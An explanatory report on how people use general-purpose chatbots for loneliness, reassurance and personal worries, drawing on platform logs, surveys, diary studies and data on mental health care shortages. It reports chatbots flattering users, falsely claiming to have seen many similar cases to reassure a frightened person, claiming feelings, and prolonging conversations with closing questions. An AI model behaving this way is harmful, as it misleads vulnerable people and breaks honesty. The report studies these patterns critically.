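# How people use general-purpose chatbots for loneliness, reassurance and uncertainty when other support is scarce

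## What appropriation means and how common it is

General-purpose chatbots are conversational AI systems that companies offer for any task a user can put into words. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their makers built them mainly for tasks such as looking things up, drafting text and writing code, but many people also use them for company, to settle a worry or to think through a personal doubt. They often do so when a friend, doctor or therapist is hard to reach or hard to ask.

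Researchers who study how people use technology call it appropriation when users put a technology to a purpose its makers did not design it for. For example, the inventors of email designed it to carry messages between people, but many people also email themselves reminders because they are sure to check their inbox. Appropriation is ordinary and is not a fault in the user or the product, but it does mean that nobody checked beforehand whether the technology suits its new purpose. That might matter when a frightened person turns to a chatbot for reassurance, though it hardly matters when someone emails themselves a shopping list.

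The first known case of people finding comfort in a program not meant to give it dates from 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA. The program picked out keywords in a typed sentence and turned the sentence into a question. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a role that lets a speaker keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing. Weizenbaum wanted to study conversation between people and machines, but some users confided in ELIZA, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed.

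### Chatbots for any task, for company and for wellbeing

Two other kinds of chatbot are meant to deal with feelings. Companies sell companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, as a friend, a partner or a character. Developers design and test purpose-built wellbeing tools for emotional or mental health support. Refoua, Gigi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, name Woebot and Wysa as examples of these tools and note that their designers worked from specific therapeutic models. By contrast, Anthropic states that it did not design Claude for emotional support and connection.

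General-purpose chatbots, companion apps and mental health chatbots overlap somewhat. A ChatGPT user can ask it to play a boyfriend, and Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, list Replika beside Woebot among products marketed for mental health support. The distinction still matters for evidence. Results from a trial of Woebot do not automatically apply to a system that will discuss grief and tax returns in the same conversation. Studies of companion apps have a different weakness, because people who install one have already decided that they want a companion. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that early research on these apps portrayed the typical user too narrowly, as a lonely or isolated person deliberately seeking a substitute for people. Someone may instead open ChatGPT to fix an email and then start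 talking about the colleague who will receive it.

Laws have the same problem. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to protect vulnerable users and to disclose that the chatbot is an AI when a reasonable person could think otherwise. Shi and colleagues consider the bill's definition of a companion chatbot reasonably broad, but they want lawmakers to state explicitly that it covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because, in their view, emotional support depends more on how people use a system than on how a company labels it. That seems right as a description, but the drawback of basing a law on use is that it would cover nearly every chatbot on the market, including those whose users mostly want help with tasks such as spreadsheets.

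Emotional support use means turning to a chatbot to be heard, comforted or advised about a personal difficulty. Loneliness is the feeling of lacking the relationships one wants. It differs from social isolation, which means having few contacts, and a person can experience either without the other. Reassurance seeking means asking a person or a chatbot to confirm that something feared is not true, in order to end the doubt. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, includes a typical case in which a user facing a six-week wait for a specialist consulted a chatbot and explained, "I was trying to put my mind at ease."

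Reliance means regularly depending on a chatbot, whether or not this does harm. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and validate the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. Shi and colleagues trace it partly to business incentives, since a company that optimises for time spent and return visits has reason to train an agreeable system. Sycophancy is particularly hazardous when people use chatbots for emotional support, because they may have no easy way to tell comfort from mere agreement.

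### What the platforms' logs show

Companies that run chatbots can count what people type. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports one such count, in which an automated system assigned each message in a representative sample to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. "Relationships and personal reflection" made up 1.9% of messages. Computer programming, which many people think of as the main use of such systems, made up 4.2%. More than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work.

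Anthropic reached a similar figure in *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), which classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective, meaning personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs, such as coaching, counselling, advice about other people, companionship or romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. The main dataset held 4,459,238 randomly sampled conversations, so 2.9% is roughly 130,000 of them. Anthropic counted conversations, whereas OpenAI counted messages, so a long exchange that counts once in Anthropic's figure may count fifty times in OpenAI's.

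These results contradict the popular claim that therapy and companionship are a primary use of generative AI. Refoua and colleagues cite a *Harvard Business Review* analysis that based this claim on posts in forums such as Reddit and Quora. People post about uses they find notable, and few would post about routine ones such as shortening a paragraph.

The low percentages depend heavily on how the categories were defined. OpenAI also sorted the same kind of data by what the user was trying to do. In OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were "asking", 40% "doing" and 11% "expressing", a class for personal reflection, exploration and play. The share is 1.9% when sorted by subject and 11% when sorted by intent, although the larger figure includes a lot of idle chat. Anthropic examined one million Claude conversations for requests for personal advice, such as whether to leave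 a relationship or take a job, and found them in about 6%, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of those requests and relationships for 12%, which would put relationship advice at about 0.7% of all conversations.

Both companies released only totals. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) instead paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories for *How People Use ChatGPT* (the two studies share a title). The histories contain 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The researchers labelled each user message as asking, doing or expressing, and gave each conversation the label that most of its messages carried. Expressing rose from a few percent of conversations to about a fifth in every country, and it also rose within individual users'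 histories. The participants did paid online piecework and two thirds were men, so these figures don't represent any country's population. Still, the rise is a reason not to treat 2% or 3% as fixed. The donated histories run well past the company counts, which stop in 2025, and they come from countries where ChatGPT use has grown fast.

### What surveys show

Surveys that ask people about their own use produce much larger shares. In November 2025, Dorit Hadar Shoval and other psychologists at Tel-Hai, a university in northern Israel, surveyed 584 Israelis aged 18 to 70, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* (2026). All of them had used ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar system at least once in the past year. The resulting paper, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, found that 29.3% had turned to such a system for emotional support or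 advice on coping. Among people in severe psychological distress, the figure was 47.0%.

Distress predicted this use better than anything else the team measured. People who worry about being abandoned also used chatbots more, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for distress. People who tend to avoid closeness used chatbots less than others who were equally distressed. This is a little surprising, since a machine might seem most appealing to people who find closeness uncomfortable. The team surveyed people at only one point in time, so it cannot tell whether distress leads to chatbot use or chatbot use leads to distress.

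In other surveys of adults, the share ranges from a quarter to a half. Refoua and colleagues collected several national estimates. Ueda and colleagues surveyed 1,805 Americans in October 2025, leaving AI out of the invitation so that it would not especially attract enthusiasts. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) briefly covered the question in a survey on another topic.

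| Who answered | What counted as use | Share | Kind of survey | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Language models for mental health support | about 24% | Academic | Refoua and colleagues |
| Respondents to a survey on chatbot privacy | ChatGPT for mental health support | 26.7% | Academic | *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* |
| Australian community members | AI for mental health support | 28% | Academic | Refoua and colleagues |
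| US adults aged 18 to 49 | AI tools for mental health concerns, at least one day in a typical week | 35.3% | Academic | Ueda and colleagues |
| UK adults | AI chatbots for mental health support | about 37% | Poll for a charity | Refoua and colleagues |
| Consumers in ten countries | AI tools for emotional or mental wellbeing | about 54% | Industry | Refoua and colleagues |

The two highest figures come from a charity's poll and an industry survey, and most of the academic figures are between 24% and 29%. The exception is Ueda and colleagues, who got a higher figure even though they asked about a typical week, which should produce a lower one than asking about any use at all. Their sample included nobody over 49 and came from a commercial online survey panel. Their question covered "GenAI tools or chatbots", which would include Woebot as well as ChatGPT, and they told respondents that mental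 health concerns could mean personal difficulties of any kind. Each of these choices probably raised the share. "A quarter to a third of users" is a fair summary of all the figures, but the second digit of any of these percentages is not very reliable.

Estimates for young people start lower when researchers count everyone, not only those who use AI. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* found that 13.1% of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked generative AI for mental health advice. The share was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, though only 147 respondents were that old. The entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy reported that a survey by the research institute RAND put the share for ages 12 to 21 at 19% by November 2025.

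In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, 65.5% of the young people who had used AI for mental health advice sought it at least monthly, and 92.7% found it somewhat or very helpful. The helpfulness figure is self-reported, and people can find advice helpful even when it is unsound.

### How 2% of messages can come from a quarter of users

A share of messages and a share of people answer different questions, and a small example is enough to reconcile them. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 messages each. That makes 100,000 messages, of which 1.9%, or 1,900, concern relationships and personal reflection. If a quarter of the users, 250 people, wrote all of these, each of them wrote 7.6 on average, about the length of one conversation. In general:

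messages per person = (share of messages × messages sent per user) ÷ share of users

With the Israeli figure of 29.3% in place of a quarter, the answer drops to about 6.5.

Real use is much less evenly spread than this. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare overall, and that even among heavy users only a small group shows a high degree of it. Ueda and colleagues classed 99 of their 638 weekly users, about 16%, as heavy users, a group that included people who used AI for mental health concerns every day, or for at least an hour on three or four days a week. In the example, the same proportion would be 40 of the 250 people. If those 40 sent 30 personal messages each, they would account for 1,200 of the 1,900, and the other 210 people would have sent three or four each.

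The personal share of messages also depends on how much people use chatbots for other things. If all 1,000 users doubled their other messages, the personal share would fall from 1.9% to just under 1%, even though nobody had confided any less. A small share can also be a lot of people. Refoua and colleagues cite platform data showing that more than a million users a week turn to ChatGPT to share suicidal thoughts or seek help with them. That is well under 1% of its users, who numbered about 700 million a week in mid-2025.

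### What each measure misses

The example shows that the two kinds of figure are compatible, but not that either is accurate, and both have limitations. A question about whether someone has ever used a chatbot for support does not distinguish a single message after a bad day from a nightly habit. NEWSru.co.il notes that the Israeli team counted both kinds of use alike and did not test whether the conversations helped or harmed.

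A yes-or-no question about whether someone has ever used a chatbot for support can hide very different habits. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* surveyed people after a wellbeing chatbot called Ash left the market. Of 154 who named general-purpose AI as a source of mental health support and described how often they used it, 78.6% used it at least weekly and 24.7% daily. About a third called it their main source of support, and roughly one in ten used it only occasionally or out of curiosity. Because the survey was built around a wellbeing tool, it probably found more committed users than a survey of the public would.

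The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Someone who spent an hour complaining to Claude about a sister may not think of it as "mental health support" and would then answer no.

Logs don't rely on people's memories, but a classifier has only the text from which to infer the need behind a message. If every message gets exactly one topic, a worried health question is usually labelled as health or information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that OpenAI's "seeking information" category holds everything from the meaning of symptoms to celebrity trivia, and that "practical guidance" does not separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. A frightened person who asks whether a lump is dangerous wants reassurance as well as a fact, but the topic label records only the request for a fact. Topic labels may miss many such cases, since in *Understanding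 Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 47.0% of respondents had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, far more than had used it for mental health support.

To see how people combine feelings with requests, one of the two researchers in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's four-country study read 400 conversations that the classifier had labelled as mostly expressing, 100 from each country. Conversations that consisted only of emotion were rare. Nearly all contained a request for information, advice or a task, and the request was about what the user had disclosed. A Nigerian user had paid a large sum to an online seller who then went silent, and asked what to do. Another user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. No second reader checked these judgements. The sample also left out conversations that the classifier had labelled as asking or doing, so it cannot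 be used to estimate how many worried questions are classed as information requests in the company counts.

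## What people ask for and how task use becomes personal

People who bring a personal difficulty to a chatbot want different things from it. Someone who has quarrelled with a brother might want to complain about him, work out why he was so angry, or practise an apology. The table lists seven common uses, with an invented request for each.

| Use | Example request | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
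| Venting | "My manager cancelled my leave again. I just need to get this out." | To be heard |
| Making sense of an event | "My friend ignored my message but posted party photos. What might be going on?" | An explanation |
| Rehearsing a hard conversation | "Play my father. I'm about to tell him I'm leaving university." | Practice and feedback |
| Coping exercises | "My exam is tomorrow and I can't sleep. Talk me through some slow breathing." | A technique that works now |
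| Company | "I just got home and nobody's here. Can we chat while I cook?" | Conversation for its own sake |
| Reassurance | "I sent a client the wrong file. Tell me I won't be fired." | An end to the doubt |
| Decisions | "Here are both job offers. Which would you take?" | A recommendation, or a way to choose |

People often ask for several of these in one conversation. Users move between venting, reflection, company and practical problem-solving as they cope with everyday life, according to the research summarised in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026).

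A reply that suits one use can be wrong for another. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) analysed 5,370 Reddit posts and their comments, many of them from communities for companion apps. One user cried while talking to an AI character and found it comforting until the character switched to standard crisis messages. The user wanted to vent, and the messages felt impersonal and made things worse. This evidence comes from a companion app, but a general-purpose chatbot could misjudge a request in the same way. Huang and colleagues also found people asking about faith, morality and the meaning of life, though the study deliberately included several religious communities.

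*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) reports a Belgian survey of 276 members of the public who had used a chatbot for mental health support. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 81.9% had discussed personal concerns, 55.1% situations in their social lives and 20.3% intimacy or sexuality. Only 13.8% had used a chatbot for companionship or to feel less lonely. Nearly all of this use involved general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT was used by 86.6% of respondents, while seven people used Replika and two used Character.AI.

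Companionship is therefore a minority use even among people who turn to chatbots for support. Similarly, companionship and roleplay made up less than a fifth of the conversations that Anthropic classed as affective in its logs.

The Belgian team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, notices at the end of newspaper and magazine articles, and lectures. People who answer such a call probably have stronger views than most users. About seven in ten respondents were women, and about four in five had received or were receiving psychological treatment. The team also surveyed 73 psychology students, offering course credit to a whole programme and excluding those who had never used a chatbot this way. The students raised much the same topics as the public sample. About 77% had discussed personal concerns and 12% had sought company. However, 15.9% of the public sample had such conversations every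 day, while none of the students did and 68.5% of them rarely had them. Recruitment may therefore have affected how often respondents used chatbots more than what they used them for, although the students were also about 25 years younger on average.

The survey's categories describe subjects, so they do not match the table's rows one to one. "Personal concerns" could cover venting, reassurance and decisions. One respondent wanted "Advice and reassurance concerning certain thoughts", which fits at least two rows.

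When respondents in the public sample gave their reasons for using a chatbot, 38.4% said they used chatbots for everything, including mental health, so they were seeking support from a tool they already used for other tasks.

### From a work email to a nightly conversation

Drift into personal use is the gradual, often unnoticed shift from asking a chatbot for help with tasks to having personal conversations with it. Shi and colleagues compare it to friendship at work, where two people collaborate, one mentions something private, the other responds warmly and the relationship changes. In one of their examples, a worker wants help with a tense email.

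Nadia's colleague has presented her analysis as his own. That evening she pastes an angry email she has drafted to him into ChatGPT and asks for a more professional version. Her draft also shows why she is angry. The chatbot returns a calmer version, adds that anyone would be upset in her place and asks whether he has done this before. Nadia had not planned to discuss it, but answering takes only a few seconds, so she describes two earlier occasions and mentions that she has started to dread Mondays. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting and suggests a way to raise it with her manager.

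Until then, Nadia had thought of ChatGPT as a writing tool, but now she thinks it is also good to talk to about work. On Thursday, after a bad meeting, she opens the same conversation even though she has no email to write. A month later, she types to it most nights before she sleeps, though she never decided to look for emotional support. She now writes about whether she chose the wrong career and whether her partner is tired of hearing about it.

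The story has five steps: an emotional task request, a validating reply, further disclosure, a revised belief about what the chatbot can do, and a return for support. Many people will stop partway, as Nadia could have done by copying the calmer draft and closing the window. If half of users continued at each of the four transitions, one in sixteen of those who sent an emotional task request would come back for support. That would help explain why many people have had a personal exchange with a chatbot but few have them regularly.

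Some of the best evidence on these steps comes from *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026), a study of 24 adults, most of them young and living in the United Kingdom. All already used generative AI for emotional support at least weekly, and none took medication for their mental health. They kept a diary for two weeks and then gave an interview. Twenty-two also uploaded a total of 75 conversations, so the researchers could read what the chatbots had written. Most of the chatbots were general-purpose, though the study did not exclude companion apps.

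Nine of the 24 participants said they had first used chatbots for other purposes and later for emotional support as well. One said it happened "accidentally", another "unintentionally", and a third had started almost as a joke. Several had been sceptical beforehand. One had asked ChatGPT only factual questions at first because they saw no point in telling a robot about feelings.

In the transcripts, the chatbots' replies encouraged disclosure. Chatbots validated or normalised the feelings of 15 participants and asked 16 participants personal questions. In 42 of the 75 conversations, the chatbot asked a personal question within its first three messages. The chatbots' messages averaged 266 words and the users' 38. Twelve participants received repeated reminders that the chatbot would be there whenever they wanted to talk. Participants chose these conversations because they were about emotional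 support, so the transcripts don't show how often chatbots ask personal questions when the subject is something else, such as a work email.

Eleven participants described the last step, in which use becomes habitual and the chatbot begins to feel close. After six months, one of them picked up the phone and started a conversation more or less automatically. Others never had long conversations. One group sent no more than two short messages at a time, as they would with a search engine. Another group wrote a few long messages, as if in a journal.

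*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people for longer and asked them twice to describe their relationship with a chatbot. Among the 331 who were still using one at the second survey, the number whose descriptions involved companionship rose from 173 to 217, and the number who described several kinds of use at once rose from 153 to 180. This suggests that companionship is often added to other uses rather than replacing them. Because the study is about AI companionship, its figures may not hold for people who use ChatGPT mainly for tasks. The figures also exclude people who had stopped using a chatbot by the second survey, who may have felt least attached.

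### Trusting a chatbot with private matters

Nadia must trust the chatbot in some sense to return to it night after night. All 24 participants in the study by Volpato and colleagues valued its convenience and personalised answers, and 17 felt safer from judgement or gossip than they would with a person. Participants saw these advantages early on, and their trust also grew through things they did themselves.

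Eleven people checked what the chatbot told them. One noted that an answer was close to what a doctor had said, and another liked being able to ask for references. Seventeen learned to shape the replies by adding background, rewriting their instructions or telling the chatbot what they disliked. One trusted the answers more because they had specified how the chatbot should respond.

Some of these are better grounds for trust than others. Agreement with a doctor is evidence that an answer is right, but following the user's own instructions makes an answer more pleasing without making it more likely to be true. Volpato and colleagues similarly distinguish trust from familiarity. People can become familiar with something without weighing its benefits against its risks, and they can easily mistake that familiarity for trust. Pet names and a customised tone may produce a lot of familiarity.

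Most participants had thought about what they were talking to. Twenty-two described the chatbot as a mixture of human and machine. To them, it could feel like a friend they couldn't see, but it processed information and did not share human experience. Some considered it objective for that reason. Twenty-one said they controlled the conversation and judged the answers for themselves.

The transcripts give some reason to doubt how complete that control was. Chatbots complimented or encouraged 16 participants, gave 11 of them advice in a confident, assertive tone and claimed to have feelings or to be present with 8. One participant had cut off contact with an abusive relative and feared that the relative would come looking for them. The chatbot falsely claimed to have seen many people in that situation, none of whom had been found. A frightened person has good reason to want to believe this,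 and checking it is much harder than comparing medical advice with what a doctor said. Thirteen participants did worry about misleading or inappropriate answers, and 12 worried about sycophancy, addiction or isolation.

### Data & Society's study of 18 American users

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed a similar group in the United States over six months for the research institute Data & Society. They recruited 18 adults through printed flyers, a TikTok video, and professional and community networks. Each already used a chatbot for mental or emotional health at least once a week, and the researchers screened out anyone in acute distress. Users of purpose-built wellbeing tools were also eligible, but everyone who joined used a general-purpose chatbot. All 18 gave an initial interview. Eight then kept a diary for four weeks, recording which chatbot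 they had used, why, and what happened, and could attach the conversation. Seven took part in two focus groups, and eight gave an exit interview.

Most participants had begun with tasks such as assignments, planning or looking things up. Later they asked for relationship advice, vented, kept a kind of journal or tried to diagnose themselves. The change was so gradual that many did not notice it. One participant could not remember how it had started, and realised what was happening only after wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting. The researchers call this "relational drift", a term from earlier work.

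These accounts add to Nadia's story by showing that many participants lacked support before they confided in a chatbot. Some had given up therapy because of the cost, or had moved away from their friends. One worked remotely, saw few people and relied on Claude as a "pseudo friend". A chatbot asking how someone is coping probably affects them more when nobody else has asked.

Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, an essay from the same project, reports that when researchers asked what time of day participants turned to chatbots, they repeatedly answered, "When I'm alone." That could be late at night, during a bout of insomnia, after a work meeting or before a date. Some found being alone the problem, while others were tired of other people's demands and used the chatbot as a refuge. Sessions in the diaries lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours, and some people kept the chat open while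 they cooked or worked. In the Belgian survey, just over half of the public sample said their typical conversation lasted fifteen minutes or less, so the American diarists were probably unusually heavy users.

Participants named several features that kept them talking to the chatbots. They most vividly described how the chatbots kept ending replies with another question, which prolonged conversations past the point where a friend would have gone to bed or a therapy session would have ended. When one participant told a chatbot to stop asking questions, it replied once more to promise not to bother them.

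Participants also discussed validation. Several called the chatbot a "yes-man", and many had written standing instructions against "glazing", slang for flattery. They were still susceptible to flattery even though they knew about it. One woman thought she could easily have been drawn in if she had been in a worse state. Another participant wished the chatbot would argue more.

Human-like behaviour also mattered, even to people who knew they were using a chatbot. Several gave their chatbots names and gendered pronouns. One man knew that the romantic persona he had built was not real, but his heart still beat faster when he talked to it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind the persona, he felt that someone had "lobotomized" her. He tried to recreate her on another platform, but the new version seemed to him like a copy of a copy.

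Data & Society compares the chatbot to a talking mirror, which reflects the tone and limits the user sets but cannot surprise or challenge them beyond what the prompt allows. The comparison fits the chatbot's flattery, but not its habit of ending replies by asking what happened next. One participant said that a chatbot's repeated questions made her "spiral worse", and that a later conversation with a human therapist settled the matter. Another felt that chatbots encouraged her to dissect situations she could have left behind much sooner.

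Vecchione and colleagues argue that these features reflect companies' interest in keeping people engaged. The interviews are good evidence that closing questions prolonged conversations, but participants could only guess why the chatbots asked those questions. Follow-up questions are also an ordinary way to find out what someone needs, and many of the British participants liked advice that fitted their circumstances. Whatever the reason for the questions, someone who wants to sleep still has to end the conversation themselves.

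Most of the 18 participants worried about dependence, flattery, privacy or overuse but kept using chatbots. Stopping would have meant losing support that was immediate, cheap and free of judgement, and some had nothing to replace it with. One participant had misgivings about taking mental health advice from a chatbot but started by asking it questions meant for friends who weren't available at the time. Another reasoned that companies would use her data anyway, so she might as well get something out of it. Others looked for a compromise, such as using temporary chats or choosing Claude because they thought it offered better privacy. One participant talked through her feelings with a chatbot but said she would have preferred a person and did not have one.

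The researchers conclude that continued use is not evidence of trust, because people may have no better option. This seems to conflict with the British study, where trust appeared to grow with use, but the two may differ mostly in emphasis. People can rely on a chatbot being available at any hour without believing everything it tells them. Participants in both studies said they took the answers with "a grain of salt", and both groups kept coming back.

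The eighteen participants volunteered to discuss their chatbot use, so they are likely to be more reflective about it than most, and keeping a diary may have made them more so. The researchers also say they began with the view that existing rules for AI were inadequate. The most important limitation for studying the drift from task use to personal use is that they recruited only people who already used chatbots for support every week. The accounts therefore describe how drift felt to people who became regular users of this kind, and the study would have excluded someone who confided in ChatGPT once and never did so again.

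### Does support usually begin by accident?

Shi and colleagues argue more broadly that emotional support from AI typically arises incidentally, during tasks on general-purpose platforms. The survey and platform figures they cite show that such use is widespread, but not how it starts. Their main experimental evidence is a 28-day trial in which preferences shifted towards confiding in AI, even in a group that was free to choose its topics. Personal conversations could produce that shift however they began, so the trial does not establish how such use starts either.

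Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, collected 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners and used a language model to classify them. In 10.2% of the posts, the relationship had grown unintentionally out of productivity use, while in 6.5% the person had deliberately looked for a companion. The researchers conclude that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally".

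That conclusion is too strong for these figures. The two groups together make up only 16.7% of posts. Within them, roughly 61% of posts described an unintentional start and the rest a deliberate one. The classification is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated it with a second language model, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately across the whole set of categories. An unexpected romance probably also makes a more popular post than a planned one, which would raise the unintentional share in a sample of top-ranked posts.

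There is also good evidence that some people deliberately seek comfort from chatbots. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care, and the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people.

Someone who now has a deliberate reason for confiding in a chatbot may still have started by accident. If a researcher had surveyed Nadia after a month, she might have answered that she didn't want to burden her partner. That would explain her nightly conversations, but not why she pasted in the email. Shi and colleagues predict this pattern, arguing that one good experience changes what people believe about AI and therefore whom they choose next time. Varadarajan and colleagues observe that people can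 begin to disclose feelings in a tool they already use without ever searching for a mental health service.

Memory could also mislead in the other direction. Some people who went looking for support because they were lonely may have come to remember it as something that "just happened", because that is less embarrassing. Thirteen of the 24 people in the study by Volpato and colleagues described stigma or conflict over their use of AI for support.

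Complete chat histories could settle much of this, because they don't depend on anyone's memory. In the histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected from four countries, conversations in which users mainly expressed feelings became more common within individual users' records, as we would expect if task use gradually became personal. But the same rise would appear if people had heard that others were confiding in ChatGPT and decided to try it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to find each person's first personal disclosure and check whether it came in the middle of a task. Accidental starts seem to be common on general-purpose chatbots, but the evidence does not yet show that they are the usual way personal use begins.

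### Product labels and actual use

If people drift into new uses, a product's label should predict their main use of it better than it predicts everything they do with it. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this by comparing 101 ChatGPT users with 103 Replika users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Participants ranked 16 roles by how well each described their chatbot, with 1 as the best fit.

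ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" (average rank 2.8) and "tool" (3.0) highest, and "friend" much lower (9.8). Replika users ranked "friend" first (4.0), but they gave "assistant" and "partner" the same average rank (7.0), even though the company sells Replika for companionship. The two groups were similar on most measures of personality and mental health, but Replika users reported more depression. The difference in loneliness fell just short of statistical significance.

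Interviews with 15 Replika users and 15 ChatGPT users showed a similar pattern. Fourteen of the Replika users mainly wanted companionship, and 13 of the ChatGPT users mainly wanted help with tasks. Yet about half of the Replika users also used Replika for practical purposes, such as writing or language practice, and about a third of the ChatGPT users had found emotional support in ChatGPT. One woman had set up one Replika as a friend and another as a mentor, and the mentor advised her on her relationship with the friend.

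Two of the ChatGPT users came to personal use in different ways. A 34-year-old man began by asking for medical information after doctors diagnosed his son with a chronic condition, and over time he began to confide in the chatbot about what the family was going through. This is much like the drift that Shi and colleagues describe. A 23-year-old man had moved to a new city, felt isolated and began to use ChatGPT like a counsellor. His loneliness seems to have come first, and ChatGPT was simply the chatbot he used.

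Many of the other ChatGPT users resisted this kind of use. Some objected that an AI cannot return feelings, and others feared "losing control" and becoming dependent. All the participants were heavy users, so casual users may move from task use to personal use even less often.

Hundreds of the Reddit posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed concerned a romantic or intimate attachment to a product that its maker offers for everyday tasks. The posts came from a community devoted to AI partners, and 36.7% of them mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Replika's users have a large forum of their own, which must account for part of the gap.

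## When care is missing, late or unaffordable

Some of the Americans interviewed for Data & Society had given up therapy because of the cost before they began confiding in chatbots. Such stories suggest that people use chatbots because mental health care is scarce. Care can be scarce because there is no provider, the wait is too long or the price is too high, and a chatbot helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

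### How large each shortage is

Mental health workers are scarcest in poor countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) reports in *World mental health today* (2025) that the median low-income country has 1.1 mental health workers of any kind per 100,000 people, while the median high-income country has 67.2. In low-income countries, the median for workers who specialise in children and adolescents is as low as 0.05 per 100,000, or one for every two million people. Refoua and colleagues cite figures showing that Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, has roughly 100 psychiatrists for 50 million people.

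In the United States, 137 million people, about 40% of the population, live in areas officially designated as short of mental health professionals, according to *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025), a report from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration. Practitioners in these areas meet 27.3% of the need, and ending the designations would take 6,800 more, according to *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*, a table from the health policy research organisation KFF.

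These figures depend heavily on the number of psychiatrists. An area generally qualifies as a shortage area if it has at least 30,000 people per psychiatrist, or 20,000 where need is unusually high, according to the trade publication Becker's Behavioral Health. A town with ten therapists and no psychiatrist could therefore qualify, though many people who confide in a chatbot would be looking for a therapist. HRSA's county figures for 2021 are more useful here. In rural areas, 45% of counties had no psychologist but only 18% had no counsellor, compared with 16% and 5% in urban areas.

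The United Kingdom's National Health Service (NHS) treats people free of charge, so staff shortages there mostly lead to long waits. An estimated 1.8 million people are on its waiting lists for mental health services. In England, 417,996 children and young people were waiting for a first contact with mental health services in the three months to April 2026, according to the NHS Alliance, a body that represents NHS organisations. Their median wait so far was 328 days, up from 280 a year earlier. There were also 189,509 adults with serious mental illness waiting for a second contact with community services, slightly fewer than the year before.

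The 328-day median covers only children who are still waiting. Children who get an appointment quickly soon leave the queue, so a newly referred child may wait much less. Figures from NHS Providers for the three months to January 2026 allow a rough estimate. In that period 204,814 children had a first contact and 396,802 were still waiting. In a stable queue:

average wait = number waiting ÷ number seen per month

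At about 68,000 first contacts a month, the estimated wait is just under six months. Yet the children still in the queue had already waited a median of 321 days, which suggests that some children are seen fairly soon while others wait a year or more. The estimate is approximate because the queue is growing and some children leave it without having an appointment.

Americans wait an average of 48 days for mental health or addiction services, according to HRSA. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026) cites a national study in which only 18.5% of psychiatrists could see new patients, and the median wait for an in-person appointment was 67 days.

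The effect of price is harder to measure because people who expect they can't afford care may never ask for an appointment. Of the 54.6 million American adults who had a mental illness in 2025, 50.9% received treatment, according to a survey by SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and substance use. Among people who felt they needed treatment but did not get it, the most common reason was thinking they should have been able to cope on their own (72.9%). In the same group, 61.4% thought treatment would cost too much, 48.3% did not have time, and 44.9% did not know how or where to get it.

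These percentages apply only to people who felt they needed treatment, and most untreated people did not. In 2024, about 29.5 million American adults with a mental illness went untreated, and 6.1 million of them felt an unmet need. Cost was a main reason that 65% of those 6.1 million went without treatment. They number about 4 million, or about 13% of everyone who went untreated. Some of the others may have stopped thinking of treatment as an option because they knew they couldn't pay for it.

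People with insurance can still have trouble finding a provider who accepts it. In 2016, only 43% of psychiatrists and 19% of other mental health providers took part in any of the 531 provider networks on the government's insurance marketplace. In 2024, about three quarters of uninsured adults who had seriously considered suicide received no mental health treatment, according to SAMHSA.

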